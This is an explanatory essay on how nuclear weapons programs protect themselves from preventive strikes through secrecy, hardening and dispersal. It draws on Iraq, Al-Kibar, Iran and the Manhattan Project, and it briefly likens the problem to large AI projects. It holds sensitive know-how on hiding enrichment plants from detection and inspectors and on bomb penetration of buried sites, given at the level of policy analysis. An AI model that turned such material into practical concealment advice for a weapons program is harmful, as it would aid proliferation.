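# Secrecy, Hardening and Dispersal: How Weapons Programs Under Threat of Attack Protect Themselves, and What Changes for Large AI Projects

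## What a weapons program must protect, and three ways to protect it

A state building nuclear weapons must run large industrial plants for years before it has a bomb. During those years a rival may bomb the plants. Strategists call this a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop another state from acquiring a capability it does not yet have. It differs from a preemptive attack, which targets existing weapons that the attacker expects to face very soon.

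A government that fears a preventive strike can protect its weapons program in three ways. Secrecy hides the program's existence, purpose or location from a possible attacker. Hardening helps a facility survive an attack once it has been found, through burial, concrete or protected entrances. Dispersal spreads the program across several sites. A major drawback of each method is that it makes the other two harder. For example, a tunnel is hard to bomb, but it is also hard to dig without anyone noticing. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from nuclear programs. It has recently interested people who think states might attack one another's largest AI projects, which are also housed in large, fixed buildings.

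Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that preventive strikes on nuclear programs are fairly rare, although governments have seriously considered them a number of times. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state struck another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack when they believed the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, which goes against the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. If that is right, a government cannot rely on threats alone to prevent an attack, and physical protection matters a good deal.

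Most of the later evidence comes from five attacks, three of which happened after those data end. L'Orient Today's *Nuclear sites in the Middle East targeted in the past* gives the date of the Israeli raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Al Jazeera identifies the American target of 1991 as the research center that Osirak had been part of. The main record for Iran is *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

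| Date | Target | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June 1981 | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Israel |
| 1991 | Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, Iraq | United States |
| September 2007 | Reactor at Al-Kibar, Syria | Israel |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Natanz, Fordow, Isfahan and other sites, Iran | Israel, joined by the United States on 22 June |
| From 28 February 2026 | Natanz, Khondab and other sites, Iran | United States and Israel |

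Most owners of these plants did not admit to building weapons. Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (2024) describes the Iraqi program of 1981 as civil and still far from a bomb. Iran has always called its program peaceful, but the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organized weapons effort until 2003. Attackers act on what a plant could make, so a peaceful purpose, real or pretended, gives it little protection.

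### Plants stay put and weapons move

A weapons program and an arsenal need different kinds of protection because a program makes weapons in fixed plants, while an arsenal's finished weapons fit on trucks, trains, ships and aircraft.

*Counterforce Revisited*, a 2005 article by Glaser and Fetter on attacking existing arsenals, estimates how much mobility protects a missile launcher. Its example is a launcher that can drive in any direction at up to 25 kilometers per hour. An intercontinental missile needs about thirty minutes to arrive, and by then the launcher may be anywhere within 12.5 kilometers of where a satellite saw it, an area of roughly 500 square kilometers. Even a one-megaton warhead, a very large nuclear weapon, severely damages vehicles only within about 2 kilometers, an area of some 13 square kilometers, so the chance of a hit is under 3 percent.

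An enrichment plant cannot move to escape an attack. Once an attacker knows its coordinates, they stay accurate for years, so the attacker can take its time planning, choose when to strike, and return if the first raid fails. The owner relies instead on secrecy, hardening and dispersal.

A stockpile of bomb material is more like a weapon than a plant, because it is small enough to move. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", so a few vehicles can carry the output of a huge plant, and a raid that wrecks the plant can miss the material. The agency estimates that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent when the attacks began in June 2025. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that this could be enough for as many as 10 bombs if Iran chose to build them, according to the Associated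 Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency can no longer say where the material is. Before the second round of attacks, it saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

### Two routes to a bomb

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), written for the US Congress, divides a nuclear weapons program into three stages: making the nuclear material, building a weapon around it, and fitting the weapon to an aircraft or missile. Making the material is the hardest stage and, apart from a nuclear test, the most visible. A competent designer can build a simple fission weapon without a test, so a rival that wants to notice the program in time has to look mainly for the plants that make the material. It looks for signatures,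 the observable traces of an activity, such as excavated rock, heat, power use, purchases or traffic.

The uranium route requires enrichment because only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. Plants usually do this with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that push the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 outward. One centrifuge separates very little, so a plant links thousands of them. Dawn's *Building and delivering a nuclear weapon* (2025) describes these installations as vast and costly.

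Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the start. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant must remove about 860 of the other atoms to reach 5 percent uranium-235, about 128 more to reach 60 percent, and only about 4 more to reach 90 percent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons* says that a country able to enrich uranium at all is often just months from weapons-grade material. The small amount of work left after the first step explains this, and it also explains why rivals worry about a plant that officially makes reactor fuel.

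The large building on this route is the centrifuge hall. It is not very distinctive, because centrifuges use much less electricity than older enrichment methods, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production*, and the hall can pass for an ordinary factory from outside.

The plutonium route starts in a reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which also works in a bomb. The used fuel rods contain the plutonium mixed with intensely radioactive by-products. Operators take the rods to a reprocessing plant, dissolve them in nitric acid and separate the plutonium, as the Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) explains. The route needs no enriched uranium, but it does need both a reactor and a reprocessing plant. The reactor is harder to disguise because it gives off heat for as long as it runs. An attacker also has reason to strike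 before the reactor starts operating, because bombing it afterward may spread radioactive material over the surrounding country. Israel hit both Osirak and the Syrian reactor before they went into service.

### The attacker's four tasks

To end a program by force, an attacker has to find the site, reach it, destroy it and stop the owner from rebuilding it. The program survives if the owner can prevent any one of these.

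Secrecy works on the first link, and it can do so at several levels. Iraq hid the existence of much of the program it pursued after 1981, and the details came out only after the 1991 war. At Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site just south of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, the location is well known but the purpose is secret. Rodgers's *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, offers three possible explanations for the construction there: a hall for assembling centrifuges, a site for other work such as metallurgy, or a clandestine enrichment plant. Satellite images alone cannot establish which is right.

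Iran has admitted the existence and purpose of one plant but not its exact location. It declared the new enrichment plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, the day the bombing started. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

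Attackers have often failed at this first task. According to Glaser and Fetter, the United States heavily bombed suspected Iraqi weapons sites in 1991, but inspectors later found that most of the real sites had escaped attack. The United States opened the 2003 war by dropping four one-ton bombs on a suspected command bunker that did not exist. Finding a tunnel entrance may not be enough either, because the hall attackers need to hit can be many hundreds of meters away inside the rock.

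Hardening works on the second and third links. To reach a site, a weapon must cover the distance, get past air defenses and penetrate whatever lies on top of the target. Glaser and Fetter put the limit for the conventional penetrating bombs of 2005 at a little under 10 meters of concrete or hard rock, and only if the target's location was known precisely. Iran's plant at Fordow, which the United States bombed in June 2025, lay much deeper.

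An attacker that cannot collapse the hall can still try for a functional kill, which means stopping the facility from working by blocking its entrances or cutting off its power or air, without destroying its interior. Something like this happened at Natanz, where the June 2025 strikes destroyed transformers and generators. Months later, Rodgers found no sign that Iran had replaced them.

Dispersal leaves each building as fragile as before but changes how much an attacker gains by destroying one. That gain depends on how the owner has divided the work. Duplicate sites do the same work, so the program survives as long as one of them does, whereas stage sites each do a different necessary step, so losing one stops the whole program. Counting sites can therefore be misleading. Of the 22 nuclear facilities Iran had declared to the IAEA, 13 were undamaged in the June 2025 attacks, but those were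 mostly research reactors, laboratories and power plants. All four declared enrichment plants were hit, if Iran's statement about the one at Isfahan is accurate.

A raid most easily fails at the last link, stopping the rebuilding. Glaser and Fetter suggest that fighter aircraft or armed drones could watch a disabled site and strike again whenever anyone tried to reopen it. That requires control of the air for as long as the owner keeps trying. It also covers only the sites the attacker knows about, and owners tend to rebuild somewhere else. Pickaxe Mountain, for example, began after a fire, probably sabotage, at a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz in July 2020, when Iran announced that it would build a larger replacement inside the nearby mountain. Rodgers compared images after the June 2025 strikes and found the bombed sites almost idle, while work at the mountain had sped up.

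A program must protect its specialists as well as its plants, because rebuilding takes people who know how. Israel attacked such people directly in June 2025. Its ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said that the strikes had killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists.

The attacker must succeed at every task, so its overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 50 percent chance of finding a plant on the surface and an 80 percent chance at each of the other three tasks. Its chance of ending the program is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 26 percent. If the owner moves the plant under a mountain, the chance of reaching it halves to 40 percent, but the digging raises the chance of finding it to 90 percent. The attacker's overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 23 percent, only slightly lower than before.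 If nobody had noticed the digging, it would have fallen to about 13 percent.

### The vocabulary of AI projects

An AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, which anyone with access can copy like any other file. A training run is the computation that sets the weights by processing a large amount of data and adjusting them a little at a time, often over weeks or months. It runs on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The chips sit in data centers, buildings that provide power and cooling. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, in which an Nvidia H100 chip counts as one and a chip twice as fast counts as two. A data center is large and fixed, like the enrichment plant, while weights are small and easy to move, like the stockpile. But unlike a finished bomb, which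 no longer needs the centrifuges, weights do nothing without chips to run them on.

### Three trade-offs

The first trade-off is that secrecy limits a program's scale and speed. A hidden program cannot recruit openly, buy in bulk or put up the largest buildings, and the hunt for spies slows its existing staff. Iran arrested more than 700 people accused of spying for Israel in June 2025, and several surviving scientists reportedly asked for new bodyguards because they did not trust the ones they had. Rodgers expects such distrust to slow any rebuilding.

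Hardening also makes a site harder to keep secret. Digging a tunnel produces spoil, the excavated rock and earth that is left at the surface or carried away, and the tunnel needs entrances and roads. Images of Pickaxe Mountain taken three months apart showed a new perimeter wall and two lengthened tunnel entrances. The builder mostly lost secrecy about the site's location, since its purpose is still disputed. How much an attacker can do knowing the location but not the purpose is a separate question.

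Dispersal also weakens secrecy, because every added site needs staff, guards and deliveries, and anyone involved may talk. The United States recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, and Iran complained about the offer in a letter to the IAEA. One informant or captured record may also reveal several sites at once, which is called common exposure. Duplicate sites at least provide a backup in return for this risk, but they require a second set of scarce machines and specialists. Stage sites may leave the owner worse off than a single plant would, because the attacker can pick whichever stage is easiest to hit.

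## Secrecy and what it costs in scale and speed

Secrecy is the easiest protection at first, because a plant that no rival knows about doesn't need hardening or a backup. It becomes harder to maintain as the program grows, since each additional worker, supplier, payment and building is one more thing a rival could notice.

### How a program leaks

The most damaging leaks often come from people. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States in January 1988, and Washington then made Taiwan shut down its weapons work. Defectors' papers and seized archives can do similar damage. The number of people who might talk grows in proportion to the staff, but the number of pairs who might discuss the work grows much faster, from about 80,000 among 400 people to more than 24 million among 7,000.

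Managers can limit this risk by telling each worker only what the job requires, but the work suffers. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first American atomic bombs, the physicist Richard Feynman took over a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines. He recalled in *Los Alamos from Below* that they had solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. Once they knew, they solved nine in three months, though better organization explained part of the gain.

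Purchases reveal a weapons program because few other customers need the same goods. A laboratory can order one special camera without attracting attention, but an order for thousands of identical precision parts is harder to explain. Reiter's 2005 article *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* lists some of what Iraq obtained abroad in the 1980s: a Japanese high-speed camera, German X-ray equipment, West German centrifuge technology, and uranium from Brazil, Portugal and Niger. Every seller had its own staff, records and government, any of which could expose the sale. A state that makes the parts at home involves fewer foreigners but has to hire more of its own people.

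Spending can also expose a secret program. A ministry can hide a few million dollars in its accounts much more easily than a few billion. Even wages can attract notice. During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, a new town in Tennessee that did not appear on public maps. According to the Nuclear Museum, people in nearby Knoxville resented Oak Ridge residents for arriving with plenty of cash and unlimited ration stamps, and recognized them by their muddy shoes.

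A reactor that runs at twice the power gives off twice the heat, but the magnetic field from a centrifuge plant's motors grows much more slowly with the plant's size. Habib (2007) calculated in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* that the field rises only with the square root of the number of motors, because they run out of step and their fields partly cancel. The field also weakens with the cube of distance, so a plant ten times as large is detectable from only about one and a half times as far away. For unshielded motors in a place with little electromagnetic noise, Habib estimates a detection range of 2.1 kilometers for 1,000 centrifuges and 3.1 kilometers for 10,000, so a searcher would already have to know roughly where to look.

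The more sites and offices must coordinate, the more they communicate, and a rival can learn something from who calls whom even if it cannot read the messages. Sudden silence can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the scientists who had been publishing must be working on a bomb.

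### Putting numbers on the risk

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of how leaks add up. The article was about supposed conspiracies such as a faked moon landing, but the arithmetic applies to any secret with many keepers. Suppose that N people know the secret and that each has a small probability p of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is

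φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as the rate of leaks per year. If leaks are independent and a single one ends the secret, the probability that it has come out by time t is

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

When pN is much smaller than one, φ is almost equal to pN. With a constant staff, the formula then reduces to

L(t) ≈ 1 − exp(−pNt)

The integral comes from a published *Correction* (2016). The original article multiplied the current leak rate by the elapsed time, which works only if the number of people stays constant. For a group that shrank over the years, this method gave a chance of exposure that rose and later fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. The correction fixed this and left the results for groups of constant size unchanged.

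Grimes estimated p from three American secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached one half by the time each story broke. PRISM involved up to 30,000 people and was exposed after six years, which gives about 4 in a million per person per year. Tuskegee gives nearly the same figure. The FBI case involved 500 people and also took six years to be exposed, which gives 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest figure to be generous to the conspirators.

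If p is 4 in a million and a program of 400 people must stay secret for ten years, pNt is 0.000004 × 400 × 10, or 0.016, and the chance of a leak is about 1.6 percent. With 7,000 people, pNt is 0.28 and the chance is about 24 percent. The table also includes results for the FBI rate, using the full formula.

| People who know, for ten years | Chance of a leak at 4 in a million | Chance of a leak at 245 in a million |
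|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.6% | 61% |
| 7,000 | 24% | over 99.9% |

The two columns are too far apart to treat either as a forecast. The estimates of p come from three secrets that all leaked, which makes leaks look too likely. But Grimes counted the agency's entire staff as knowing about PRISM, which makes leaks look too rare. A scientist in a dictatorship also has more to fear from talking than an American official does.

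The model is more useful for comparing programs. At low leak rates, the risk of a leak depends on the number of staff multiplied by the duration of the work (N × t), so halving the staff does not help if the work then takes twice as long. A thousand people working for five years and 500 people working for ten both add up to 5,000 person-years. Cutting staff lowers a hidden program's risk only if the job then takes less total labor.

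These figures are also a lower bound for a weapons program at any given p, because Grimes counted only leaks by insiders. A hostile intelligence service also recruits informants, intercepts messages, watches suppliers and photographs buildings, all of which add to the risk. If this outside effort added 0.05 a year to the leak rate whatever the program's size (an invented number), the ten-year risk would rise to about 40 percent for 400 people and 54 percent for 7,000. The small program would still be safer, but by much less than before.

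### A huge secret that failed in one direction

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak and ran at large scale for about three years. If all of them had known its purpose, the full formula would put the chance of an inside leak at around 70 percent, even with the lowest value of p. Most did not know. People in Knoxville could see that something big was going on at Oak Ridge, but many of the workers there did not know what it was.

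Germany and Japan never learned how far the Manhattan Project had got, but the Soviet Union learned a great deal about it. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, each gave the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb without knowing that the other was spying. Stalin therefore already knew about the project when President Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to him in July 1945. Both physicists had approached the Soviets themselves out of political sympathy, and Germany had no comparable supporters inside the laboratory. Los Alamos could not have withheld the information from them without stopping the work, because they needed to understand the bomb to help design it.

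Germany could not have bombed the Manhattan Project's plants in Tennessee even if it had known about them. The project is therefore good evidence that a government at war can keep a very large secret from some of its enemies for a few years, but weaker evidence about hiding from a rival with both spies and bombers within reach.

### The small footprint of a centrifuge plant

Oak Ridge also shows how hard it was to hide the older methods of enrichment. Its gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, had a building of about 44 acres and employed some 12,000 people. It pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, and each pass enriched the gas so little that the plant needed thousands of stages in a row. Such a plant is hard to shrink because it needs all those stages however little uranium it processes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* says the size and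 huge power consumption of diffusion plants make them difficult to hide.

A centrifuge enriches uranium far more in one pass than a gaseous diffusion stage does. Habib estimates that 1,000 machines of the P-2 type, a Pakistani design, could produce the IAEA's "significant quantity", 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium, in a year. They would need roughly 500 square meters of floor and 200 kilowatts of power. K-25 covered more than 300 times that area, although it also did far more enrichment.

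Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (quoted in Milan (2025), *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*), similarly says that a plant making enough for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, for perhaps as little as $20 million in 2014. Needing so few people helps a program stay secret. If 50 people keep the secret for ten years, the risk of a leak is 0.2 percent at the lower leak rate and about 11 percent at the higher one, not counting hostile spying.

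The usual search methods work poorly on so small a target. Satellite images can show what is happening at a plant whose location is known, but one more building of 500 square meters does not stand out among the thousands in any industrial region. Sampling the air for uranium is also difficult because, as Habib explains, the gas inside the pipes is below atmospheric pressure, so a leak mostly draws air in. Iran's plant at Natanz was much larger than the one in this example, and it still took an Iranian opposition group to reveal where it was.

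A plant small enough to hide produces less. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a modest plant, built to fuel one power reactor, could make enough highly enriched uranium for about twenty bombs a year. Habib's figures give nearly the same result: a large reactor needs about 110,000 units of enrichment work a year, and the 25 kilograms for one bomb take about 5,000, so the same work would yield enough for 22 bombs. A government that chooses the cafeteria-sized plant must therefore wait years for a small arsenal and keep the secret all that time. Converting a fuel plant to weapons work mainly means connecting the same machines differently, so the government could instead build one openly and hide only its purpose, but a rival would then know exactly where to aim.

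Kemp uses the history of twenty countries and formerly secret British and American studies to argue that almost any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Iraq's experience is a reason for some caution about how quickly a state can do it.

### Iraq, 1981 to 1991

Before June 1981 most of Iraq's nuclear work was visible. Its centerpiece was Osirak, a French research reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Reiter says France refused to sell the type of reactor Iraq had wanted, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. French technicians worked at Osirak permanently, and IAEA inspectors were to visit as often as every two weeks.

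Within three months of the Israeli strike on Osirak, Saddam Hussein released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and put him to work on a secret bomb program. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors could then keep confirming that the reactor was in ruins while the secret program grew elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their factories.

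Reiter writes that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. His two sources for these numbers are Jafar's memoir and Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whom several colleagues and inspectors have accused of exaggeration. But estimates made after the 1991 war are of the same order. The experts cited in the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* thought the program had employed at least 10,000 people. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that David Kay, a leader of the inspections, told the US Senate that the program had about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. It also reports that an initial cost estimate of $5 billion later doubled.

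Many of these people probably knew little. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* suggests that only a few hundred were key individuals. Even if everyone had known, and the staff had grown steadily from 400 to 7,000 over the decade, for an average of 3,700, the chance of an inside leak would have been only about 14 percent at Grimes's lowest rate. If that rate is right, it is not very surprising that Iraq kept the program hidden.

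Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic isotope separation, in which magnets bend beams of uranium atoms and the lighter ones curve more sharply. Oak Ridge had used it during the Second World War, in machines that filled whole buildings and used a great deal of electricity. The United States dropped the method soon afterward, and the details had been in print for decades. Western analysts did not expect anybody to revive it, so nobody was looking for it, and that is the main reason Iraq could hide such a large, energy-intensive process for years.

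Iraq's second method was the centrifuge. From 1987 to 1989 it tested an early model that vibrated badly and used a lot of power, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*. West German technology helped, but by August 1990 Iraq still had only one working centrifuge, along with equipment to make more and plans for a secret plant of 1,000. Jafar expected that plant to be ready in 1993 or 1994. David Albright, a former inspector, estimated that the two methods together would have yielded enough uranium for two bombs by 1995 and for about three a year by 1997. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) likewise estimates that Iraq would have had a small arsenal by the middle of the decade if it had not invaded Kuwait.

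After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam ordered a crash program to make a bomb from reactor fuel that France and other suppliers had delivered and the IAEA was monitoring. Some inspectors later thought the program could have produced a device by mid-1991. Reiter doubts it, because the Iraqis had yet to build the centrifuges for the last step of enrichment or solve several problems of bomb design.

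The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* records that the target list contained two nuclear sites when the war began in January 1991, and that inspectors eventually found more than twenty. Tuwaitha was on the list and took heavy damage. American aircraft also attacked the research center at Al Atheer, which the Pentagon said they had "neutralized". But the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991) reports that American aircraft never hit Al Furat, a centrifuge program site, because planners had mistaken it for an ordinary industrial plant.

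The bombing destroyed or damaged many of the program's buildings, but important equipment survived and Iraq hid it from the inspectors. The program's scientists and engineers were almost unharmed. The inspectors eventually demolished what the bombing had left, but they didn't know the full extent of the program until 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected and Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents.

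### Whether the Osirak strike slowed Iraq down

Reiter argues that the 1981 strike on Osirak achieved little because the reactor was a poor source of plutonium, although for two decades many people in Washington and Jerusalem credited the strike with keeping the bomb out of Saddam's hands. Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made range from the CIA's 1 kilogram a year to Israel's 8, and a bomb needs at least several kilograms. Diverting enough for one weapon would have required moving radioactive rods about 1,200 separate times in front of French technicians. It would also have used up suspicious amounts of fuel, which France could have stopped supplying. Reiter adds that the attack strengthened Saddam's determination and moved the work out of the inspectors' sight.

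Jeremy Tamsett has made the most careful case for the other side. He argues in an article that the strike forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which was harder, and that Iraq had no bomb by 1991 as a result. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes Iraq would have produced 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, far above other estimates, and that unsolved problems of bomb design would have delayed Iraq on either route.

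Tamsett and Reiter also disagree about how much secrecy itself hampered the program. Tamsett says that going underground at several sites strained coordination between scientists and engineers. Reiter objects that Tamsett gives no examples, that Saddam's government had also kept people apart before the strike, and that Iraqi physicists presented enrichment results to one another at a conference in 1984. There is little evidence for either view.

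Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the strike started a secret weapons program but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Iraq's earlier effort had lacked clear direction and organization, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, which draws on the same research. Imad Khadduri, who worked in the program, told Ynet that the scientists had only been "dabbling" until the attack. Reiter, by contrast, dates Saddam's order to build a bomb to December 1979, before the strike.

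That date matters because the dispute is about what Saddam would have done if Osirak had survived. If he was going to start a secret program anyway, the strike destroyed a reactor and cost him some time. If the strike persuaded him to start one, it replaced a closely watched reactor with a hidden program nearly twenty times larger. The Iraqi accounts support the second reading, though they come from participants who had reasons to blame Israel or to play down their own earlier work. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment from two years after the raid, called the strike a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. Both conclusions have held up fairly well.

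Iraq spent a decade and billions of dollars on its secret program without producing a bomb. Secrecy was only one cause. Iraq was also at war with Iran for most of the period, and Braut-Hegghammer describes gross inefficiencies in the program.

### Al-Kibar

Syria relied even more on secrecy. With North Korean help, it built a plutonium-producing reactor at Al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in its eastern desert. American officials said in April 2008 that Syria had added outer walls and a false roof, which hid the building's resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The site also lacked the air defenses, heavy security fence and cooling tower that normally mark an important nuclear site, so from above it looked like a large, plain warehouse.

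The disguise worked for several years, until early 2007, when Israeli agents reportedly copied photographs of the interior from a Syrian official's computer. The building stood above ground with no missile batteries around it, so it had no other protection once Israel knew what it was. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in one night that September. The defenses Syria had omitted would have given it some chance of surviving the raid, but they would also have made observers wonder what was there.

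Syria denied that it had been building a reactor, cleared away the wreckage within weeks, and put up a new building on the site. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor. Syria is not known to have tried again. The Arms Control Association's article takes this as a sign that bombing can end a program if the country lacks the scientists to rebuild. Braut-Hegghammer similarly argues in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that a state at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive and have trouble finding suppliers. Keeping a program small to hide it therefore has a second disadvantage, because too little may be left after an attack to start over.

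### How often hiding has worked

Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) compares states' strategies for getting nuclear weapons. Some, like the Soviet Union and China, were strong enough to race for the bomb without much fear of being stopped. Others, such as Israel and Pakistan, had a powerful friend that tolerated their efforts. Narang calls the states that had neither advantage and relied on secrecy "hiders". Iraq and Taiwan were among them, but only South Africa succeeded in getting a weapon.

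This record does not prove that secrecy is a bad choice for the states that make it. They hide their programs because they expect an attack or heavy pressure, so they would probably have done badly with open programs too. Some states may also have hidden programs and given them up before anyone noticed, and no study can count those.

South Africa did not keep its secret perfectly either. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed the test site it was preparing in the Kalahari Desert, and American and Soviet pressure made it abandon the test. It went on to build six bombs and admitted to them only in 1993, after taking them apart.

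## How much protection burial gives against bombing

Unlike the reactor at Al-Kibar, a buried plant can survive discovery, at least for a time. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), a study for the US government, describes two main kinds of underground facility. In a "cut and cover" design, the builder digs a pit, puts up a concrete structure and covers it with earth. The enrichment halls at Natanz were built this way. The other kind is a tunnel dug into a mountain, as at Fordow and Isfahan, which can have far more rock overhead.

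### How a bomb gets through rock

An ordinary bomb explodes at the surface and loses most of its energy to the air. A penetrating bomb has a long, narrow steel case with a hard nose, fairly little explosive, and a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is deep in the ground. It gets that deep purely because it is heavy, slim and fast.

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, published equations for this in 1967, based on tests. Young (1997), in *Penetration Equations*, gives a later version. For all but slow impacts, it has the form

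D = c × S × N × (W/A)^0.7 × (V − V₀)

D is the depth the bomb reaches, and c is a constant that depends on the units. S measures how easily the ground gives way, and N measures how sharp the bomb's nose is. W/A is the bomb's weight divided by its cross-sectional area. V is the speed at impact, and V₀ is a small correction of about 30 meters per second.

The exponent of 0.7 makes it very hard to reach greater depths with bigger bombs. To double the depth at the same speed, W/A has to rise by a factor of 2.7. If the bomb keeps its shape, it must be 2.7 times as long and 2.7 times as wide, which makes it almost 20 times as heavy. The largest American penetrating bomb weighs 13.6 metric tons, so the enlarged version would weigh about 265, more than a fully loaded B-52 bomber. Lengthening the bomb without widening it would bring the weight to only 37 tons, but the bomb would be more than 16 meters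 long and much more likely to bend or snap when it hit.

Extra speed helps more, since depth rises almost in proportion to it. But a bomb without an engine gets its speed by falling, and ignoring air resistance, it must fall about 4.6 kilometers to reach 300 meters per second. To reach 600, it must fall four times as far, about 18 kilometers, which is higher than bombers fly. A rocket motor could supply the speed, but if the bomb hits fast enough, its case or fuse fails on impact.

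Hard rock reduces the depth further. In Young's equation, S falls slowly as the rock gets stronger, so rock four times as strong cuts the depth by about a third. A bomb also goes deeper into fractured rock than into solid rock of the same type. An attacker that has never drilled into a mountain usually doesn't know well how strong or how fractured its rock is.

When the bomb stops, it explodes and sends a shock through the surrounding rock that can do damage well below the bottom of the hole. The shock weakens quickly because it spreads in every direction and uses up energy crushing rock. As a rough rule, the distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its energy, so reaching twice as far takes eight times the explosive. Even a shock too weak to bring down the target's ceiling may wreck centrifuges inside, because they spin so fast.

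The walls of an open tunnel stop a blast from spreading out, so it can travel a long way along the passage and keep much of its force. A bomb that explodes inside a facility is therefore far more destructive than the same bomb exploding in solid rock a few dozen meters above. Some fuses can detect when the bomb has broken into an open space, or count the floors it has passed through, and set it off there, according to TWZ's *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* (2026).

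### The GBU-57

The 13.6-ton bomb is the GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, which the Pentagon developed with Fordow in mind. Only the United States has it, and only the B-2 stealth bomber, which carries two, is certified to drop it in combat.

News reports commonly say that the GBU-57 can penetrate 60 meters, or 200 feet. The New Arab's *Did the US destroy Fordow or just delay Iran's nuclear programme?* traces this figure to a 2012 congressional report, which says "up to" 200 feet. The Jerusalem Post is more useful because it gives separate figures for 200 feet of earth and 60 feet (18 meters) of reinforced concrete. Granite is more like concrete than earth. American officials do not discuss the true figures. One official declined to go beyond what was already public when a reporter asked about targets deeper than Fordow, according to TWZ's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator’s Results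 From Iran Strike Will Inform Its Future*.

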